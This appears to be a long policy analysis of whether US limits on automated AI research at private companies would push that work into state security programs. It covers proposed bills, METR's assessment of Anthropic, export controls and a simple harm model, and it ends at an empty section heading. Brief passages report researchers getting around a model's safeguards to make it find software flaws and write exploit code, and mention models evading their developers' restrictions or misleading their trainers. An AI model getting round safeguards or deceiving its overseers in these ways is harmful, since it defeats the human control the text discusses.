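# Whether limits on private AI developers would push automated AI research into state security programs

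## What would be limited, and how the work could move to the state

Automated successor training, which most writers call recursive self-improvement, means using AI systems to design, train and test the next AI model with little or no human direction. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already give much of this work to their own systems, but people still direct it. In 2026 several members of the US Congress proposed banning, licensing or monitoring the practice, and more than a thousand AI company employees asked the government to help make it possible to control the pace.

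One objection to such limits is that a law written for companies might not cover a state security program, meaning research that a military, an intelligence agency or a nuclear weapons agency runs or pays for, often in secret. The law might even give a government a reason to take over the work that companies had to stop. Displacement is the movement of restricted work from companies into a state security program because of the restriction. If the government would have built up its own program anyway, the restriction has not displaced anything.

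### Which steps AI does and which people keep

A large AI model gets its abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output fits the data or scores well. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides the many tasks surrounding this computation into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee the training run. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next.

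By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, which the company suspected was also somewhat high.

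Claude also runs experiments well once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more ambitious trial, a group of Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves.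 But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

People still choose the goals. To see how long that might last, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model from five months earlier. The sample favors the models because the researcher had made a mistake in every case. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time, so the models are still far from replacing a good researcher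 who is working well.

"Autonomous", then, is a claim about who sets the direction and who judges the result. Anthropic expects to be heading toward a future in which AI does most of the development while people still do both of those things. In a second future it describes, AI systems design and refine their own successors, the supply of computing power determines the pace, and people are left with oversight and verification. Anthropic also considers a stall in progress but thinks it unlikely. Only the second future is fully automated successor training, but the shift toward it is gradual. Anthropic has already found that review becomes the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can review it, which gives every developer a reason to take people out of that step as well.

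### The position in late 2026

The best outside evidence on how far this has gone is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over about eleven weeks, METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer can grade, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed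 about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" at the steps that matter most in training a model. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

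A doubling of overall progress implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while capability grows twice as fast, efficiency has to grow perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving efficiency takes both research labor and computing power for experiments. If those two count equally and the computing power does not change, progress in efficiency rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra settles on about ten times, which she calls very uncertain. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the increase at about twelve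 times. If these figures are even roughly right, a rule that took AI out of the research would remove most of the company's effective research labor.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" a threshold for AI-driven research in its safety policy. In the November 10 amendment, it announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones.

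The policy's threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic invoked the second test, the doubling of progress, and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was close to replacing its staff. Anthropic would therefore already be doing the restricted activity under a law that used the doubling test, but not under one that used the replacement test. Even good access to a company does not settle whether it has met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by July 15, yet Zinner notes that most of the relevant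 researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the October version of the filing and identifies "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. By his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this, and will not slow down alone.

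### The limits on offer

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled on September 23, 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause work on any model whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence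 had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such models.

This bill would cover automated successor training in two ways. Its pause would stop large training runs whether people or AI systems directed them, and it also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's ability to modify its own functions. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar presented these traits as part of the ban. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference is large for a company whose models already rewrite the code that trains them. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and President Trump had repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI that same week.

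Representative Ro Khanna of California plans to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal guardrails existed and an agency had approved the activity. Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, also reports that the agency would license both the training and the deployment of models, and that independent auditors placed inside every frontier developer would report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties. As of September 29, Khanna had released a summary of the bill but had not introduced the text.

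George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in the House. The bill would monitor automated AI research without forbidding any of it. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, explains that the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how well AI systems carry out AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could request a developer's internal figures, including estimates of how much work it completes without human review, and their tests of a model before release would have to cover its ability to do research autonomously. The sponsors want to fill a real gap in public information. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a study from a Georgetown University research center,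 public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

All three proposals will lapse unless Congress enacts them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to start again.

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' statement, has no legal force and proposes no rule. It appeared on July 28, 2026, with more than 1,200 signatures, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The central request, as quoted by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, is that the US government support an international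 effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want to be able to slow down if necessary, but they are not asking for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. IFP, a Washington think tank, has sketched how a slowdown might work. The government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research, and when a developer crossed one, incentives would shift its computing power and talent to other work, such as new applications of existing models.

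Anthropic had made a similar conditional offer in its June essay, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret while the rest stop may take the lead. A credible pause would also have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

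### Three routes to the state

If one of these limits became law, the restricted work could still continue under the state through an exemption, a contract or a takeover. Each would require something different from a government.

A national-security exemption is a clause or legal presumption that keeps defense and intelligence work outside a law. Where one applies, an agency that already trains models continues its work, and only its position relative to the companies changes. Research would be displaced to the state only if the agency then expanded to take on work the companies had to stop, for example by hiring researchers whose projects had become illegal in the private sector. The Sanders–Casar summary uses the phrase "person or entity", but whether that wording covers a federal agency is a separate legal question.

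Through a contract channel, a company does for a security agency what it may not do on its own account, and its staff and chips can stay where they are. Similar close working arrangements already exist. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites news reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was placing half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Cyber operations differ from training a successor model, so this example does not show whether such an arrangement could be used for forbidden research.

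A takeover gives the state control of the research itself. The clearest form is nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. In soft nationalization, the company stays privately owned, but the state gains increasing control over it through contracts, reporting duties, access rights and orders. Goldstein mentions one such order, also from June 2026, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most recent frontier models. A single order like that leaves the company in charge of its research. State control of this kind builds up gradually, and there is no agreed point at which a private company has effectively become a state program.

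The definition of soft nationalization also covers parts of the proposed limits. Khanna's licenses and resident auditors would give a federal agency access to every frontier developer, and the Monitoring Act would add requests for data. But those powers would go to civilian regulators, who would use them to check the research or hold it back. Soft nationalization would count as displacement only if a security agency directed the research, or at least decided that it should continue. The routes can also overlap. An agency with an exemption may still need a contractor's engineers, and a company that can do its most important research only under one agency's contract would find it hard to refuse that agency's other requests.

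## The case that limits on companies would push the work into state programs

The displacement argument often appears as one item in a longer list of ways in which a ban on AI research could go wrong, and the people who make it seldom spell out every step. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. The limit binds companies but not the state.
2. The state wants the capability that companies may no longer pursue.
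3. The state can obtain that capability, alone or with contractors.
4. State work would be less visible or less safe than company work.

Critics conclude that the limit could do more harm than good. Each of their premises is harder to establish than it looks, and even if all of them were true, the conclusion would not quite follow.

### What each premise needs

Lawmakers might exempt the state from a limit. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks a ban would make some exemption unavoidable. He argued this in a 2025 debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public supported building it. In the transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball reasons that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence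 is safe without building at least large parts of it. Somebody would therefore need permission to continue, and "only the specially sanctioned group is allowed to conduct this research". He feared this would produce a monopoly, perhaps "a global governmental cartel of some kind".

Tegmark replied that a law could instead require companies to prove to independent experts that their systems are safe, as drug makers do. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, makes a similar point about regulators in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. Ball's mechanism is therefore a serious problem for a flat ban with one authorized research project, but a much smaller one for a licensing system like Khanna's. Ball also dislikes licensing, but for a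 different reason. He thinks it would help a small group control the technology, which could happen without any research moving to the state.

A state can also escape a limit by ignoring it. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole point out in *Stop the AI Pause* that the Soviet Union disregarded a treaty against biological weapons programs and pressed ahead quickly with its own. That treaty applied to governments, so closing the legal exemption would not be enough to defeat the first premise unless someone could also check that states were complying. Carlsmith thinks that one country could become fairly confident that another was not building new data centers, but would find it much harder to rule out a secret, state-approved effort to improve the algorithms.

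There is plenty of evidence that governments want advanced AI. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) describes a January memorandum, with a classified annex, in which the Secretary of Defense ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that would have the Pentagon plan for AI developments that might threaten the country or "create strategic opportunities" for it. But the second premise requires more, since an army can want excellent AI without wanting systems that design their own successors. Tegmark distinguishes a race for economic and military dominance, which a country wins with tools it can control, from a race to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He expects governments to avoid the second race because they would lose power themselves, but that depends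 on their believing the danger is real. Carlsmith points out that an actor who does not believe in it may rush ahead whatever anyone else does.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that the gap between civilian and military uses of AI is unusually small, so armed forces can easily repurpose civilian advances. This gives the objection only limited support, because effective limits on companies would stop the civilian advances that armed forces repurpose. The state would then have to continue the research itself, which takes researchers, chips and working methods that are now mostly in companies.

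Ball has also voiced the worry about secrecy. By 2026 he was joining OpenAI, and in an interview about the move, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he discussed a voluntary federal program for testing models before release. Intelligence agencies mainly run the program, and its details are to be classified. He was alarmed that officials might test models the public does not know exist against standards nobody may disclose. Yet the models in that program belong to companies, and companies keep secrets too, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. The fourth premise therefore requires comparing two kinds of partly hidden work, and treating company research as open would be too generous.

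### The state stays free, or the state does more

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that a limit on companies would make anything worse, because an agency might do the same research with or without it. The argument has a weak version, in which the limit doesn't apply to the state, and a strong version, in which the limit causes the state to do more. The limit could backfire only in the strong version. In the weak version, it achieves less than its supporters hope but still removes the companies' share of the danger.

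Writers on both sides use the weak version, usually about foreign governments. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) doubt that restricting innovation in liberal democracies would lower the long-term chance of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They prefer to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the government's ability to regulate later. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour start from the same observation but want a worldwide prohibition. They argue that a plan cannot prevent superintelligence if it leaves adversaries free to build it. The weak version therefore supports extending a limit to other countries at least as well as it supports abandoning the limit.

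Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, proposes a mechanism for the strong version of this case. Belrose predicted that if some countries paused, governments elsewhere would promote their own research to "leap ahead of pause countries while they have a chance". The extra foreign research would then be a consequence of the limit, because the limit created the opportunity. She gives no example of this having happened.

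At home, limits on companies would most likely push research into state programs by depriving the state of a supplier, if they did so at all. The Pentagon memorandum calls for systems whose components the military can replace "at commercial velocity", which depends on companies continuing to produce better ones. If a law stopped them, the department would have a reason to fund research whose results it now buys. The law would also free up skilled people and expensive chips, making a state program cheaper to staff and equip. Both effects are plausible, though an agency could also decide that the last legal commercial model was good enough for its purposes.

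Some state takeovers would not count as displacement even if they followed a limit. Winter and Bullock summarize a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that national security concerns will lead the US government to prohibit private work on transformative AI and spend trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. If Aschenbrenner is right, those concerns would cause both the prohibition and the project, so the government would take over the work whether or not Congress had earlier passed a safety law. An earlier law could at most make the project start sooner or grow larger.

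### How much displacement it takes

A small calculation makes the strong version more precise. The numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities involved. Take the expected harm from the restricted company work as 1, and suppose that companies obey the law and stop all of it. Let *d* be the share of that work that the state takes up because of the limit, and let *k* be the harm of a unit of state work relative to a unit of company work. The displaced work then causes harm of *d* × *k*, so the limit lowers expected harm when

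*d* × *k* < 1.

If the state takes up 30 percent of the work and does it twice as dangerously, the product is 0.6 and harm falls by 40 percent. At 60 percent, the product is 1.2 and harm rises by 20 percent. The break-even share is half of the work when *k* is 2 and a quarter when *k* is 4. If state work is no more dangerous than company work, the limit can increase harm only if *d* is greater than 1, meaning that the state responds with a program larger than all the work the companies had to stop. An alarmed government might do that, but the objection usually rests on a much weaker claim.

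State work that would have happened anyway does not belong in *d*. Call its amount *s*. Total harm is 1 + *sk* without the limit and *sk* + *dk* with it, so *sk* cancels out of the difference. Suppose that an agency would have done 0.5 units of such work anyway, that *k* is 2, and that the limit adds 0.3 units. Total harm falls by a fifth, from 2 to 1.6. Someone who blamed the limit for all 0.8 units of state research would compare 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 with a baseline of 1 and wrongly conclude that the limit had raised harm by 60 percent.

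This makes *d* hard to estimate. Growth in a classified budget after a law passes is weak evidence of the law's effect if the budget was already growing, or if the same alarm led both Congress and the agency to act. Estimating *d* requires comparing the existing program with the one that would have existed without the law, and outsiders may be unable to see even the existing program.

### What the formula leaves out

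Some of the work could also move abroad. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power in other countries, and the least safety-conscious researchers to join foreign laboratories. Similarly, Leahy and Alfour think a ban on new American data centers would lead companies to build overseas or put the money into better algorithms. Suppose that in the favorable example above, where the product was 0.6, a further fifth of the work moved to foreign laboratories three times as dangerous as the original companies. That would add 0.6, bringing the total to 1.2 again. The limit would then backfire even though the domestic state had taken up less than a third of the work.

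The formula also makes harm proportional to the amount of research. That assumption suits a danger like theft, where each additional project gives thieves another target, but it suits loss of control less well, because a single system might be enough to cause it and a smaller program might take longer to build that system. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a program with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow this progress by reducing research overall, although automated research could speed it up.

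The product *d* × *k* leaves out the value of delay itself. Carlsmith weighs delay against the dangers that safe superintelligence might remove. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He calculates that, even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A limit could therefore be worth having even if *d* × *k* were close to 1, provided that researchers used the time to make AI safer and got their findings to whoever was working in secret.

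A government's best choice also depends on what it expects rival states to do. In an example of Carlsmith's, a government puts the chance of human extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. The government has good reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and the extra power may not be worth it. A public limit on companies could help persuade a rival to hold back, but much of that benefit would disappear if the rival suspected that the research had continued in a military laboratory. Even a small *d* could therefore do a lot of damage abroad, and so could a *d* of zero if the rival did not believe it.

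### Whether state work would be more dangerous

Secrecy is the usual reason to put *k* above 1, because fewer outsiders can notice a mistake and staff who see one may have no lawful way to tell the public. But secrecy also keeps dangerous methods from spreading. Leahy and Alfour complain that AI companies publish important techniques, lose trained employees to foreign competitors and sell access to models that Chinese developers then use to train their own. If the main worry is that more groups will learn to build such systems, a closed program might be safer.

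Military aims raise *k* more clearly. An armed service may want a model that carries out an attack well, whereas a company can earn money from one that refuses to help. A program under a single chain of command would also give whoever controlled it an unusual way to hold on to power. Carlsmith's main concern about restraint is that it could concentrate power this way. He worries most about plans that put AI development into a single project or depend on one country's military supremacy, and much less about ordinary domestic regulation.

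Having fewer competitors could lower *k*. Companies racing one another have little time for safety tests. A single national project could use part of its lead to run them, if it were willing to and if that lead were secure against foreign rivals as well as the domestic companies it had replaced.

Better physical security is the most concrete advantage of state work. Leahy and Alfour note that AI companies, unlike military contractors, do not follow the federal export rules for weapons technology or require their employees to hold security clearances. They also note that unauthorized people have already gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Guards and clearances would make it harder for a foreign agency to steal a model, but they would do much less to stop a model from misleading the cleared staff training it.

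## The case that capability, not regulation, draws the state in

Some analysts reject the displacement argument because they think governments take control of AI research once models become useful for war and espionage, whatever the law allows companies to do. If they are right, most future state research belongs in *s*, the amount that would happen without limits on companies, and those limits would add little more. The United States in 2026 offers a test, because models improved quickly that year while no federal law limited automated AI research.

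### Control without ownership

The soft nationalization thesis is the most detailed version of this view. Its supporters observe that American companies lead the field, that their models will shift the balance of power between states, and that the US government treats military and technological superiority as a top priority. They infer that officials will gradually take control of frontier developers, adding measures as each new danger or foreign advance seems to require them. This reasoning does not involve limits on private research, so the prediction would hold even in a country with no AI law.

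Supporters list thirteen sets of measures, which they call policy levers. They fall into four groups, each running from mild to drastic:

| Area of control | Milder levers | More drastic levers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Inspections, resident officials, one-off contracts | Government-appointed executives, merger into a federal agency |
| Development and use | Reports on large training runs, checks on customers | Approval of each large run, state control of computing, bans on research |
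| Security | Cybersecurity standards, clearances for key staff | Classified research, conscripted researchers, a federal off-switch |
| Ownership and profit | A minority stake, a special tax | A majority stake or full purchase |

Supporters do not expect the government to buy the companies, mainly because milder levers could get Washington most of what it wants with less money and disruption. A takeover would remove the competition that produced the American lead, provoke long legal fights and disrupt an industry with more than $1 trillion of private money in it. Critics reply that these obstacles are typical of an ordinary industry, and that a government sufficiently frightened of superintelligence would find the money and the legal authority. Supporters accept that this could happen, but think officials would need several years to become so alarmed and would try the milder levers in the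 meantime.

The list includes licenses and bans on research, so regulation and state control cannot be rival explanations under this thesis. Concern for national security motivates officials to act, and they then choose a measure, which may be a limit on companies. Supporters also expect Washington to refuse any general slowdown that does not include China. In that case, a ban strict enough to displace much research would be unlikely to pass.

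In 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast a more abrupt government project, like the Manhattan Project. The government has since announced no plan to merge the frontier developers into such a project. The dates he suggested have not arrived, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong, but so far Washington has used milder measures and left the companies in private hands.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, puts such measures in a likely order. The government first seeks visibility, through reporting rules, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then moves to conditional permission, gaining a say over who may use a model and when a company may release it. Operational integration follows, with classified development work, secure facilities and government-directed computing capacity. Ownership becomes a serious option only if all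 these steps fail or a crisis occurs. Displacement could begin with operational integration, when a security agency starts to direct research.

The article gives four triggers that could push Washington that far:

- a model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning;
- officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability;
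- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models;
- a geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

None of the four is a law, but a law could make some of them more or less likely. Reporting rules would mean fewer surprises for officials. A ban might mean more surprises by driving work into hiding, and if it slowed only American companies, it would also make a Chinese lead more likely. Regulation could therefore draw the state in indirectly, even if capability and rivalry were the immediate causes.

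### A year without limits

It was not a federal limit on automated AI research that drew the state toward AI companies in 2026. The Trump administration began by removing rules. In January 2025 the president told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, and that July's AI Action Plan called for dismantling regulatory barriers, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). By late October 2026, even a duty to disclose how companies use AI to build new models was still only an advocacy group's proposal, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

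In April, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Anthropic needed no legal authority for this, since a company may choose its customers. The Cairo Review describes the restriction as Anthropic's decision, whereas Klare writes that Anthropic and the administration both sought to limit access. Klare adds that experts soon realized other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would have them shortly.

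The restriction eased on June 9, when Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes in Anthropic's tests to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

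The Cairo Review argues that a company that withholds a model on these grounds has already conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. This is a fair point about releases, but it applies less easily to research, because a company can keep a finished model from the public without accepting that an agency should train the next one.

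On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump invoked only the general authority of the Constitution and federal law. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

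Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. However, it leaves agencies' existing powers intact, and those powers affected Anthropic ten days later.

In August, the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the resulting framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners stayed secret. Observers disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, criticized the order as too weak, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Yet Conner's *The Many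 Open Questions* (2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, and The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives believed the government expected early access whether or not any rule required it.

The order's threshold concerns hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing its successor but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside it. That matters more here than whether companies can refuse.

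**The restriction on Fable 5.** On June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to a Bloomberg report in the News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

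*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal provisions the letter relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, a regulation, requires a license where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown says that extending the second to every foreign person in the world had no precedent.

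It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that training produces. Commerce previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival who collects enough answers can use them to train its own model. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules already exempt compiled software, which a determined rival can also take apart. On June 23 an Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

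The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws, and in one case write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic called this a narrow bypass in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later found that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. These were Anthropic's own tests, but the government made no detailed public case of its own. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

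On June 26, Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction. On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models and said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work beside its evaluators, and significant computing power for testing and joint research. Anthropic had asked for a transparent process set out in statute, but it got its model back after a private negotiation. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that the terms still need scrutiny.

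The state's involvement grew further in October, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

### How far the evidence reaches

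These events show that a government can move toward control of AI companies without first restricting their research. They are fairly good evidence that capability mattered, since the same president had been removing rules a year earlier and the models had changed far more than the law. But other things had changed too. Klare mentions models that had evaded their developers' restrictions, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Anthropic's own warnings may also have alarmed officials. An equally capable model from a company on better terms with the administration might have met a milder response.

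All three episodes were disputes over who could use a finished model. No agency took over Anthropic's training runs or told its researchers what to work on. In The Cairo Review's terms, the government reached conditional permission for 18 days and then returned to something closer to visibility. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks said during the dispute that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible, which suggests it was not trying to take over the work. The state came closest to the research itself when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the new models. A company whose models write most of its code could lose much of its research capacity that way, but this would not move the research into a state program.

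The events of 2026 also cannot show what limits would have done, because estimating *d*, the displaced share, requires at least one case with a restriction, and that year had none. Limits could still push research into state programs even if states sometimes get involved without them.

Defenders of the displacement argument can also use the soft nationalization thesis to support their case. If the US government leaves AI companies in private hands because influencing them is cheaper than owning them, a ban that deprives it of those suppliers removes that reason.

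As an illustration, suppose an agency values a new capability at 100 and could develop it alone for 70, a net gain of 30. While companies are free to work, it can buy a slightly less suitable version, worth 90, for 10. That gain of 80 is larger, so it does not build its own. After a ban, the agency can get only the last legal model, worth perhaps 30 at the same cost of 10, for a gain of 20. Building is now the better choice, so the ban has caused a new state program. If the agency's own program would cost 85, however, its gain would be only 15, and it would use the old model instead. The reply therefore depends on how well a government could manage without the companies, and it applies mainly to bans. A monitoring law, or a licensing system that approved most applications, would barely affect the private supply.

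Supporters of limits can also use this thesis. If governments step in when models become militarily useful, a limit that delays such models also delays when officials want to take control. In the example, the agency would for some time value the next capability at less than 100, and possibly at less than 70. The delay helps only while foreign developers are also slow. A Chinese model with the same abilities would alarm U.S. officials just as much as an American one, and they would have no influence over the company that made it.

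## The case that the state should hold this research

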